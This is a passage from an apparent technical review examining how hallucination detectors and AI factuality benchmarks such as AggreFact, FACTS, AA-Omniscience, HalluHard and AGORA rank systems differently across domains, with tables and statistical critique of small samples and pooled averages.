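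| Domain | Base rate | Wrong answers | Right answers | Self-Consistency AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 2.5% | 5 | 195 | 0.932 |
| Open-Domain QA | 74% | 148 | 52 | 0.64 |
| Scientific | 93% | 186 | 14 | 0.677 |

The AUROC of 0.932 was computed from only five hallucinations among 200 answers. It is the average, over those five, of the share of right answers with a lower error score. The bootstrap can only resample these five, which happen to have fairly similar scores, so its interval looks too narrow. A sixth hallucination that scored higher than only half of the right answers would have lowered the AUROC to (5 × 0.932 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.86, which is below the lower end of the interval.

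All five hallucinations also came from one model, SmolLM2. The other three made no errors in this domain, so their AUROCs are undefined. On SmolLM2's answers alone, the detector's AUROC was 0.778. Of the 975 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, 225 are within SmolLM2 and 750 pair one of its errors with another model's right answer. For the overall AUROC to be 0.932, the detector must have ordered about 98% of those 750 correctly. It could do so if SmolLM2's answers, right or wrong, vary more than the other models' answers. The interval doesn't measure how well the detector would find errors by the other three models.

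*HalluScan* acknowledges that the estimate is based on five errors and urges caution, but it still recommends Self-Consistency for domains with few hallucinations, on the evidence of a single domain. The paper also says the Scientific domain's 93% base rate provides ample cases. That domain has many wrong answers, but right answers are the scarce class there, and it has only 14 of them.

The overall ranking is uncertain too. Self-Evaluation, a second detector in which the model rates its own answer, leads on pooled AUROC by 0.688 to 0.638, while Self-Consistency leads by 0.686 to 0.627 on the mean over combinations of model and domain. The 95% interval for the second difference runs from a 0.123 lead for Self-Consistency to a 0.014 lead for Self-Evaluation, so either detector could be better on that measure. AUROC is defined for only nine of the twelve combinations, and only one of those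 is from the commonsense domain. At that domain's hallucination rate, collecting 50 hallucinations would take about 2,000 answers.

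## Published cases: verifiers that change places between sources

### News summaries grouped by age

By 2022, researchers had annotated thousands of machine-written news summaries for factual errors, many of them by outdated models. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, suspected that new verifiers were mainly getting better at finding errors that current models no longer made. They combined nine annotated datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact, removed duplicates, and relabelled by hand 100 summaries on which two datasets disagreed. All the summaries came from two collections of articles, CNN/DM and XSum. Within each collection, they grouped the summaries by the model that wrote them:

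- **Old:** models that predate the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.
- **Middle:** early Transformers such as BERTSum and GPT-2.
- **Newest:** BART, PEGASUS and T5, then the state of the art.

The table gives the balanced accuracy of six of the nine verifiers they tested.

| Verifier | CNN, old | CNN, middle | CNN, newest | XSum, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% | 65.9% |
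| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 67.0% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% | 56.1% |
| ChatGPT-ZS | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% | 62.6% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% | 73.1% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 61.6% |

QAFactEval, which checks a summary by generating and answering questions about it, came first on CNN summaries written by old models and fifth on those written by the newest. An overall score would hide this drop, because old models wrote 70% of the CNN test summaries. When each group is weighted by its number of summaries, QAFactEval averages 75.6% and ChatGPT-ZS, a simple ChatGPT prompt, averages 71.7%, but ChatGPT-ZS leads by 4.6 points on the newest group.

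The ranking also changed with the news source. DAE was the best verifier on the newest XSum summaries but sixth of nine on the newest CNN ones. Its developers had trained it on human labels for XSum summaries, which may explain some of its lead there.

These figures also depend on how each verifier's cut-off was set. In the table, every verifier that returns a score has a separate cut-off for each dataset and age group, chosen on validation data. Tang and colleagues repeated the test on the newest summaries with a single cut-off per verifier. SummaC-Conv fell from first to fifth on CNN, at 61.0%, and QuestEval rose to first, at 70.2%, though its lead over second-placed QAFactEval was not significant. DAE still led on XSum, significantly ahead of all the others. A verifier's rank in a regime can therefore depend on whether its users have labelled data from that regime to set the cut-off.

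LLM-AggreFact kept this design's yes-or-no labels, balanced accuracy and separate scores for CNN and XSum. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) lists its contents, and the only AggreFact summaries included are those by BART, T5 and PEGASUS. LLM-AggreFact does not group its other datasets by model age. These "newest" AggreFact models date from around 2020, so the CNN and XSum scores are now weak evidence about summaries by current models.

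### Jev and GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims

In October 2026, Do Rosario and Atef compared two verifiers on LLM-AggreFact. Jev, a commercial verifier from TypeSafe, returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. GPT-6 Astra is a general language model from OpenAI, and they instructed it to answer with one word. Both judged the same 495 claims by the same written criteria. At list prices, a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra, 187 times as much.

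Their macro balanced accuracies were 73.27% for Jev and 73.83% for Astra. The 95% interval around the 0.56-point gap runs from a 5.6-point lead for Astra to a 4.5-point lead for Jev. The results for the eleven datasets, each with 45 claims, look much less alike:

| Dataset | Unsupported claims | Jev | Astra | Jev minus Astra (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 8 | 60.5% | 46.1% | +14.4 |
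| WiCE | 35 | 87.9% | 80.7% | +7.1 |
| RAGTruth | 4 | 92.7% | 87.8% | +4.9 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 27 | 67.6% | 63.0% | +4.6 |
| LFQA | 24 | 84.2% | 81.8% | +2.4 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 7 | 80.5% | 79.1% | +1.3 |
| ClaimVerify | 8 | 84.8% | 85.6% | −0.8 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 38 | 64.8% | 67.5% | −2.6 |
| REVEAL | 34 | 72.9% | 80.5% | −7.6 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 6 | 61.5% | 71.2% | −9.6 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 7 | 48.7% | 68.8% | −20.1 |

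(The gaps come from unrounded scores, so some differ by 0.1 from the rounded ones.)

The gaps average 6.9 points in size, but they nearly cancel, so the merged average hides them. It is much less clear whether the gaps reflect lasting strengths and weaknesses, because the largest ones depend on very few verdicts.

Only one set of counts fits all the published scores and totals. By those counts, Jev accepted all seven unsupported summaries on AggreFact-CNN and Astra accepted four. On the 38 supported summaries, Jev made one mistake and Astra two. Three unsupported summaries therefore account for the whole 20-point gap. The verdicts differ on at most six of the 45 summaries, too few to show a real difference between the systems.

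The ExpertQA gap has a different cause. Astra accepted only 11 of the 37 supported claims there, while Jev accepted 17. Jev also caught six of the eight unsupported claims, while Astra caught five. Both systems were far stricter than the annotators, Astra more so. The table comes with a warning from do Rosario and Atef against drawing conclusions from any single dataset.

### The approval gap

One difference between the two systems is statistically clear. Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims (23.2%) and Astra 28 (14.1%). Jev alone accepted 22 of these claims and Astra alone 4, which gives a p-value of 0.0005, or 0.005 after a Holm correction for the paper's 13 tests. The gap is 9.1 points, with a 95% interval of 4.6 to 13.6 points.

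However, this gap is itself a pooled average, and the counts behind it are uneven:

| Claims | Unsupported claims | Accepted by Jev | Accepted by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-XSum | 27 | 13 (48%) | 2 (7%) |
| AggreFact-CNN | 7 | 7 (100%) | 4 (57%) |
| Other nine datasets | 164 | 26 (16%) | 22 (13%) |
| All | 198 | 46 (23%) | 28 (14%) |

Eleven of Jev's 18 extra approvals come from one-sentence XSum summaries, and three more come from CNN summaries. Without XSum, Jev's rate would be 19.3% and the other system's 15.2%, with a p-value between 0.07 and 0.12, depending on how many XSum errors the two systems share. Removing the dataset with the biggest gap shrinks almost any difference, so this is not a fair test of the other ten datasets. The study is still good evidence that Jev approves more unsupported claims in this mix of sources, but only weak evidence that it does so outside news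 summaries.

Jev also has the higher balanced accuracy on XSum. Astra caught 25 of the 27 unsupported summaries but accepted only 6 of the 18 supported ones, while Jev accepted 15. Someone who mainly wanted to block unsupported summaries would still choose Astra.

The same trade-off decides which system wins overall:

| Measure, all 495 claims | Better | Jev | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro balanced accuracy | Astra | 73.27% | 73.83% |
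| Pooled balanced accuracy | Astra | 79.3% | 79.6% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | Astra | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Supported claims rejected | Jev | 18.2% | 26.6% |
| Accuracy | Jev | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Macro F1 (mean of the two classes) | Jev | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Correlation of verdicts with labels | Jev | 0.582 | 0.581 |

Jev labeled 58.4% of the claims as supported and Astra 49.7%, while the annotators marked 60% as supported. Jev accepted 25 more supported claims than Astra and 18 more unsupported ones, so its accuracy is slightly higher. On this mix of claims, Astra's errors do less total harm if accepting an unsupported claim is more than 25/18, or about 1.4, times as harmful as rejecting a supported one.

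A small prompt change reversed which verifier scored higher. Before publication, Do Rosario and Atef noticed that Jev's instructions listed a wrong name as a reason to reject a claim and Astra's did not. They added the phrase to Astra's prompt and reran Astra. Its score rose from 73.06%, just below Jev's, to 73.83%, just above it. Nine verdicts changed, all on supported claims, so the approval gap stayed the same. Jev's score had moved by 0.8 points between two runs with identical instructions, which is more than the final difference between the two verifiers' scores.

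Do Rosario founded and runs CustomGPT.ai, whose retrieval products include claim verification, and Atef works there. The company pays both vendors for access and has a commercial interest in cheap verification, so it benefits from a finding that the cheaper system ties the other at 1/187 of the price. But Do Rosario and Atef released every prediction, and their clearest statistical result counts against the cheaper system.

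### Two other verifiers on the same benchmark

Godbole and Jia found a similar near-tie between older systems. They tested five verifiers on LLM-AggreFact's development data and divided RAGTruth into its four sources, which makes 14 regimes. GPT-4-turbo scored 76.9% in macro balanced accuracy, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a much smaller model built for checking claims, scored 76.7%. GPT-4-turbo led in eight regimes, the smaller model led in five, and they tied in one. The smaller model's largest lead was 5.5 points on WiCE (85.3% to 79.8%), and GPT-4-turbo's was 4.4 points on RAGTruth's recent news (80.6% to 76.2%).

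The order in the macro average depends on whether RAGTruth is split more finely than the other sources. GPT-4-turbo led on three of RAGTruth's four parts and tied on the other, so counting the parts separately gives more weight to a source on which it does well. If RAGTruth counts once, at the mean of its four parts, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B leads by 76.2% to 75.8%.

Even where the two verifiers scored about the same, they often flagged different claims. In five of the 14 regimes, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. On ExpertQA, their balanced accuracies were 60.8% and 60.0%, but GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while the smaller model's rates were nearly the reverse.

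GPT-4-turbo accepted 71% of the unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 70%. Jev and Astra also accepted most of the unsupported claims they judged, though there were only seven. The agreement across all four verifiers suggests that the regime is difficult. The 20-point gap between Jev and Astra is weaker evidence that Astra handles it better.

### Using verifiers to rank other systems

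A research team may not care about individual verdicts if a verifier can correctly rank the models whose text it checks. Godbole and Jia tested whether verifiers can do this, using pairs of answering models. For each pair, they used the human labels to determine whether the models' error rates differed significantly, then checked whether the verifier's verdicts led to the same conclusion.

Which verifier did better again seemed to depend on the source. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4-turbo was wrong on 5 of 15 pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was wrong on none. On summaries of council meetings, GPT-4-turbo was wrong on 3 of 15 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on 5.

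The detailed counts make this reversal less impressive. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B found no significant difference in any of the 30 pairs, the same result as a program that always answered "no difference". The human labels also showed no differences in the interview pairs, but they showed five in the council meetings, all of which the model missed.

As a second measure, Godbole and Jia calculated the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between each verifier's ranking and the human ranking of six answering models on each of six datasets. GPT-4-turbo averaged 0.84 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 0.67. They tied on LFQA, and GPT-4-turbo led on the other five. But in the pairwise test across eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo made more mistakes, 26% against 20%. Rank correlation uses the order of all six models, even if their error rates are close, while the pairwise test penalises a verifier for finding differences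 that the human labels do not confirm.

Verifiers with nearly equal scores can also give very different estimates of a model's error rate. On the interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo and a smaller verifier, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, had balanced accuracies of 68.5% and 68.8%. One summarising model had a true error rate of 19.2%, but the estimate was 6.3% from GPT-4-turbo's verdicts and 31.4% from MiniCheck-RoBERTa's.

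### Signals from inside the model

The verifiers so far judge a claim against a document. Other detectors look for signs of an error in the answering model's internal state, and these too can change places between domains. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* compared three such signals in Llama 3.1 8B. Hidden Score and Matrix Entropy measure how spread out the model's internal representation of the text is, and Attention Score measures how strongly each word-piece attends to itself. The table gives their AUROCs on the most severe factual errors:

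| Domain | Hidden Score | Matrix Entropy | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three merged | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Attention Score ranks first on the merged data but last in mathematics. Every signal also scores far lower on the merged data than in mathematics. Each signal's typical level varies more between domains than between right and wrong answers, so a correct answer in one domain can easily score higher than a wrong answer in another. Merging can therefore lower an AUROC as well as inflate it.

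The paper's remedy is to compare each answer's score with the scores of altered versions of the same answer. The researchers changed the number in the answer by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction and measured how unusual the original's score was by comparison. On the mildest errors, the merged AUROC rose from about 0.55 to 0.96 for the first two signals and to 0.89 for Attention Score, which put Attention Score last.

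The experiment was artificial in ways that favour these results. The researchers wrote the answers from a template and fed them to the model, so the model did not generate the errors itself. They created each wrong answer by adding a number to the right one, much as they created the altered versions. Each AUROC is also the highest value from any of the model's 32 layers. The best layer was 30 or 31 for mathematics, and mostly 14 to 16 for history and counting.

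### Do the reversals repeat with other models?

A reversal that appears with several answering models is less likely to be an accident of one test. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) can be used to check this because it tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets with each of four answering models. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the overall score is the plain mean of the 17 AUROCs, reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

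With Llama 3.1 8B, the two best detectors are SAPLMA (78.42) and PRISM (78.27). Both train a small neural network on the model's internal states, but PRISM first adds a prompt meant to improve the signal. PRISM trails overall but leads on 10 of the 17 datasets. The table shows PRISM's AUROC minus SAPLMA's for six of the datasets and overall:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
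|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA (science problems) | +10.6 | +1.1 | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | +8.2 | −7.5 | −29.7 | −15.0 |
| RAGTruth | +2.2 | −8.3 | −13.1 | −7.5 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | +1.5 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| XSum (news summaries) | +1.1 | +5.8 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −5.8 | −4.8 | −11.9 | −6.3 |
| All 17 | −0.2 | −2.6 | −6.4 | −4.4 |

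Most of the reversals do not repeat across models. PRISM's largest lead with Llama 3.1 8B, on TheoremQA, almost disappears with the other three models, and its lead on HotpotQA becomes a large deficit. Of the ten datasets on which PRISM led with Llama 3.1 8B, it leads with every model on only two, SQuAD v2 and XSum. If a coin toss decided which verifier led with each of the other three models, we would expect PRISM to keep its lead on about one of the ten. SAPLMA's lead on GSM8K is more convincing because it is at least 4.8 points with every model.

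Some of the biggest gaps probably come from tiny samples. All the HotpotQA scores for Qwen3 8B are multiples of 1/128, as they would be if the test set had only 64 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, for example from eight wrong answers and eight right ones. The 29.7-point gap would then depend on about 16 answers.

In the tables, the detector HaloScope also has the same AUROCs, to two decimal places, with both Llama models on nine datasets, which suggests a copying error. None of the more than 1,100 AUROCs is below 50, although many detectors are close to chance and should sometimes fall below it. The evaluation may have reversed the direction of some scores separately for each dataset, which would inflate the AUROCs of the weakest detectors.

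Reversals are rare when one detector is much better than another. SAPLMA beats verbalised confidence, in which the model states how sure it is, on all 17 datasets with three of the four models. With Llama 3.1 8B, it leads by 14.6 points on average and by at least 3.6 on every dataset. Unlike verbalised confidence, SAPLMA needs labelled training examples from each dataset. On xLAM, a test of tool use, SAPLMA and a similar detector, MIND, are the top two with all four models.

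### Four kinds of evidence, four orders

Detectors that use different kinds of evidence can differ far more than two similar ones. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (September 2026) compares several kinds on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Its own method, keyword perturbation, finds the word or phrase that most affects the model's choice between two candidate answers, removes it, and measures how the model's preference changes. The table shows this method and three others, with means calculated from the paper's AUROCs:

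| Method | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 | 0.85 |
| Internal states ("Aiersilan-style") | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 | 0.79 |
| Agreement between answers (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 | 0.72 |
| Outside evidence (MiniCheck) | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 | 0.71 |

SelfCheckGPT and MiniCheck differ by only 0.01 on the mean, which masks much larger gaps on individual datasets. MiniCheck leads by 0.41 on ScientistQA, which asks the model to choose between two scientists, but trails by 0.28 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, where it is close to chance. Sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps this large. They are partly due to different inputs, since MiniCheck had the scientists' full profiles on ScientistQA and SelfCheckGPT did not. For someone with good reference documents,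 the ScientistQA result is far more relevant than the mean.

Keyword perturbation has the highest mean and leads on TriviaQA and DROP, but trails two of the other methods on GSM8K. The paper argues that the method works best when a misleading phrase distracts the model from something it knows, while arithmetic mistakes are spread over many steps. Its classification of errors only partly fits this explanation, since distraction accounts for 57% of the errors on DROP and 47% on GSM8K, but only 11% on TriviaQA, where the method does best.

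The same detector can also score very differently in two studies of the same model and dataset. For SAPLMA with Llama 3.1 8B, *When the Wrong Key Wins* reports an AUROC of 0.840 on TriviaQA and 0.719 on GSM8K, while Li and colleagues report 0.917 and 0.830. These differences of 8 and 11 points are larger than most of the gaps between SAPLMA and PRISM with that model, so a detector's score from one paper should not be compared with another detector's score from a different paper.

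## Published cases: answering models that lead in one domain and trail in another

Many of the gaps between verifiers depend on a handful of claims. Tests of answering models often have hundreds or thousands of questions in each regime, so some of their reversals are less likely to be due to chance.

### FACTS: documents, images, memory and search

Google DeepMind (2025) launched the FACTS suite in December 2025 with results for 15 models. The suite has four parts:

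- **Grounding.** The model writes a long answer that a supplied document must support.
- **Multimodal.** The model answers about 1,500 questions about images, such as which genus a photographed butterfly belongs to. An answer counts as accurate if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the image, the reference facts or common knowledge.
- **Parametric.** The model answers 2,104 short questions from memory. Wikipedia contains every answer, and the makers kept only questions that a set of open models found hard.
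- **Search.** The model looks for the answer with a search tool.

The table shows the FACTS Score (the mean of the four parts) and the accuracy on each part for five of the 15 models. The figures, with 95% intervals, are from Cheng and colleagues.

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 46.1 ± 3.6 | 76.4 ± 1.8 | 83.8 ± 1.6 |
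| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 46.9 ± 3.6 | 63.2 ± 2.0 | 63.9 ± 2.0 |
| GPT 5 | 61.8 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 44.1 ± 3.5 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 77.7 ± 1.6 |
| GPT o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 39.9 ± 3.5 | 57.1 ± 2.1 | 74.8 ± 2.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 39.2 ± 3.5 | 30.6 ± 2.0 | 73.2 ± 1.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads overall by 6.7 points but trails its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 5.2 points on grounding. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval around that gap is ±2.9 points, so the reversal is probably real. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.8-point lead on images could easily be due to chance.

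The totals for GPT o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus differ by only 0.7 points, which masks large gaps by input type. Claude leads by 25.9 points when a document is supplied and trails by 26.5 when the model must answer from memory. Someone who wanted answers about a supplied contract would have had good reason to choose Claude, even though it ranks just below GPT o3 overall.

Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 ranks higher depends on the weights. Gemini leads on grounding, images and memory by an average of 4.9 points, and GPT 5 leads on search by 13.8 points. Search counts for 25% of the total, which leaves Gemini ahead. By the break-even formula, GPT 5 would move ahead if search counted for more than 26.3%, with the rest shared equally.

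Pairs like these are common. The 15 models form 105 pairs, which gives 420 comparisons over the four parts. In 112 of these (27%), the model that trails in the total leads in the part. In 66 of the 112, the gap is larger than its 95% interval. If the models were all equally good, chance would produce only about ten reversals that large.

There are 12 reversals on memory, 30 on images, 33 on grounding and 37 on search. Memory has the fewest because it has the most influence on the total. Its scores range from 15.8% to 76.4%, while search scores range only from 60.0% to 83.8%. Even with equal weights, the parts on which models differ more have more influence on the ranking.

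The score for a single input type can also hide a reversal. On images, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores slightly higher than GPT 5 and covers the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%), but GPT 5 avoids contradictions more often (64.7% of answers against 58.8%). A user who would rather have an incomplete answer than a wrong one might choose GPT 5.

The intervals don't account for mistakes by the automated judges. In tests against human labels, the judge for images had a macro F1 of 78.2% on contradictions and 72.3% on coverage. Google built the suite, and its own models came first and second on it. The models in these results date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is better evidence about averages than about which model to use now.

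### AA-Omniscience: what a wrong answer costs

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a test of memory in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The topics belong to six domains: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then marks each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the Omniscience Index is

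index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A model that refuses every question scores 0, as does one that gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, both answered 39% correctly but guessed more. Their published rates imply that Claude gave wrong answers to about 31% of all questions, Grok to 39% and GPT-5 to 49%.

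The index subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. If the penalty were below about 0.4 points, Grok 4 would have ranked above Claude. A ranking can therefore depend on how an index weights different kinds of answer, as well as how it weights domains.

Refusals cannot cause Simpson's paradox in the index because refused questions stay in the denominator, but they can cause it in the benchmark's "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct.

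Models from three laboratories led the six domains at launch. Jackson and colleagues sensibly conclude that users should choose a model by domain when knowledge matters, but different leaders are weak evidence that the models have different strengths. The top three were within five points of each other overall, and the 95% interval around one model's score in an average domain of 1,000 questions is about ±5 points. If three models were equally good, the same one would almost never lead all six domains. Jackson and colleagues found that the index hardly varied over ten runs, but those runs repeated the same questions, so they don't measure how much the result depends on the choice of questions.

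Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2, run at three different settings, now holds the top three places overall, with a best score of 67. The overall scores do not show whether it also leads every domain. Artificial Analysis presents the domain results as a heat map with colours scaled separately in each domain, so the colours do not show how many points separate two models.

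Which model leads still depends on the measure. At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its score of 67 means it answers about 12% wrongly. When it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Two Gemini 4 models do so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate on the leaderboard, so they answer fewer than 4% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis also combines the benchmark with eight others in its Intelligence Index, where a weakness in one domain is even harder to see.

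### HalluHard: the order changes with web search

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in three-turn conversations. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model playing the user asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers.

In law, research and medicine, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looks up the source and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. In coding, the judge looks for invented packages, functions or arguments and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds any. The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that did best with web search.

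| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking has a better mean than Claude and leads in law, research and medicine, the three domains with citations, but trails in coding. With search, the two models swap places on the mean and in all four domains.

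How certain these gaps are depends on the number of conversations as well as claims. Mistakes within a conversation are related, because models often repeat their own false citations in later turns. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation domains and sampled up to five claims per response, for at most 1,500 claims. They used all 200 coding questions, for 600 responses.

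As a cautious check, we can count each conversation as a single observation. The 13.2-point gap in coding with search then has an interval of about ±8 points, and the gaps of 23.0 points in research and 19.6 in medicine have intervals of about ±13, so all three intervals exclude zero. Under the same count, Claude's 6.5-point lead in coding without search could be due to chance. Its 2.6-point lead in law with search could be due to chance even if all the claims were independent.

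Much of the gap in the research domain comes from how the models search. Both rarely cited nonexistent papers (6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and 7.0% for Claude), but the cited source did not support the claim 51.6% of the time for GPT-5.2-thinking and 29.5% for Claude. GPT-5.2-thinking more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the search results, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedic sources. The domain result therefore reflects both the model and its search tool, and might change if the tool could open PDFs.

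A team choosing a model for coding can use the coding column, but comparing columns is risky because they measure different things. A coding response with one invented function counts as a complete failure. If the judge scored legal answers that way, and each answer contained five independent claims, each with a 30% chance of error, 83% of the answers would fail. The mean in the last column averages these two kinds of rate.

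The average over the three turns also hides opposite trends. In later turns, hallucinations became more common when models had to cite sources and less common in coding, where follow-up questions were usually narrower.

In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. Results did not clearly depend on domain, which counts against subject as the main cause of uneven performance. For art and research, they used the same question templates for obscure real items and for invented ones. Models tended to guess about the obscure works and papers but more often declined to answer about the invented ones. This suggests that splitting questions by how well known the facts are may reveal more than splitting them by subject.

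### Vectara's leaderboard: the same categories are hard for most models

Evidence for more stable rankings comes from Vectara, which sells retrieval tools and a hallucination detector called HHEM. For its leaderboard, Vectara has models summarise articles and uses HHEM to judge the summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes the original 2023 version. The new version, from late 2025, has over 7,700 articles in ten categories: technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. Vectara classed 3,792 as low complexity and 3,939 as high.

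Vectara reports that models vary, but that the differences between categories are consistent on average. Hallucination rates were also higher on complex articles and tended to rise with length. A category that raises every model's error rate by about the same amount does not change their ranking, so this consistency is evidence against frequent ranking reversals between categories.

However, the evidence is limited in two ways. First, an average pattern can be consistent even if two models with similar scores rank in a different order in several categories. Second, HHEM scores every summary, so if it wrongly flags more legal summaries than sports summaries, its errors will make law look harder for every model and produce a consistent pattern.

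Vectara calculates each model's hallucination rate only on the articles it summarised, so refusals can affect the order. The launch ranking limits this effect by including only models that answered at least 95% of the time. Even so, if a model with a 3.3% hallucination rate refused 5% of the articles and would have failed on all of them, its rate on the full set would be 8.1%. This case is unlikely, but a difference of nearly five points is enough to reorder models near the top.

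The launch results match one of the reversals in FACTS, where Gemini 3 Pro had the highest FACTS Score but came fourth on grounding. On Vectara's benchmark, it hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and missed the top 25, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller model from the same company, came first with 3.3%. Two benchmarks from different makers show Gemini 3 Pro doing worse at staying within a document than its overall standing suggests. The benchmarks agree only partly, since GPT-5 came third on grounding in FACTS but hallucinated in more than 10% of its summaries for Vectara.

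Comparing Vectara's old and new leaderboards cannot isolate the effect of domain on model rankings, even if we label the old one "general" and the new one "professional". The number of articles went from 1,000 to over 7,700, the new articles are longer and more complex, and Vectara changed the prompt. A model could drop in rank because it handles long texts badly or because the new instructions suit it less, even if it is equally reliable in law and sport.

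Running both prompts on both sets of articles would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the articles, but not the effect of subject from that of length. To separate those, an evaluator could compare categories within the new leaderboard, where every model receives the same prompt, using articles of similar length and complexity.

### AGORA: the leader is fourth in finance

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on *AGORA*, a set of 362 questions about 9,664 documents in eight professional domains. Each model works as an agent, searching a domain's files and running calculations until it can submit a single number. Because *AGORA* tests office work, it measures more than factual accuracy.

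Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest accuracy overall and in five of the eight domains, but it comes fourth in finance. The table converts the published percentages of the four best models into numbers of correct answers.

| Model | Business (50) | Finance (39) | Law (35) | Technology (55) | All domains (362) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 16 | 18 | 27 | 215 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 34 | 198 |
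| GLM-5.1 | 19 | 22 | 18 | 29 | 181 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 | 18 | 18 | 26 | 166 |

Gemini ranks fourth in finance, but it is only six answers behind GLM-5.1, which ranks first. The difference would be significant under McNemar's test only if GLM-5.1 had solved every finance problem that Gemini solved, plus six more. Even then, the p-value would be 0.03 before any correction for having picked one domain out of eight.

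The business result is much stronger. Gemini answered 17 more business questions correctly than GPT-5.5, a gap of 34 points with an interval of about ±18. Outside business, both models answered 179 of 312 questions correctly, so Gemini's entire overall lead of 17 questions comes from business.

That weakness may depend on the software around the model. The main results use a minimal program that lets the model type commands. Guo and colleagues repeated 104 of the questions, 13 per domain, with two other programs. GPT-5.5 answered 5 of the 13 business questions with the original program, 7 with OpenClaw and 10 with OpenHands. Thirteen questions are too few for a firm estimate, but the change is a reason not to call business a weakness of GPT-5.5 itself. Gemini was not in this comparison, so we don't know whether it would keep its lead with better software.

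The selection of questions may also have favoured Gemini. Guo and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models all solved, so *AGORA* is a hard subset selected partly on GPT-5.5's results. They later gave 102 of the discarded questions to Gemini and GLM-5.1, which solved 92% and 95%, and they take this as a sign that the discarded questions were easy for strong models in general. But GPT-5.5 had solved all of them, so removing them probably lowered its score slightly more than Gemini's.

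### LivingArena: equal domain weights hardly matter

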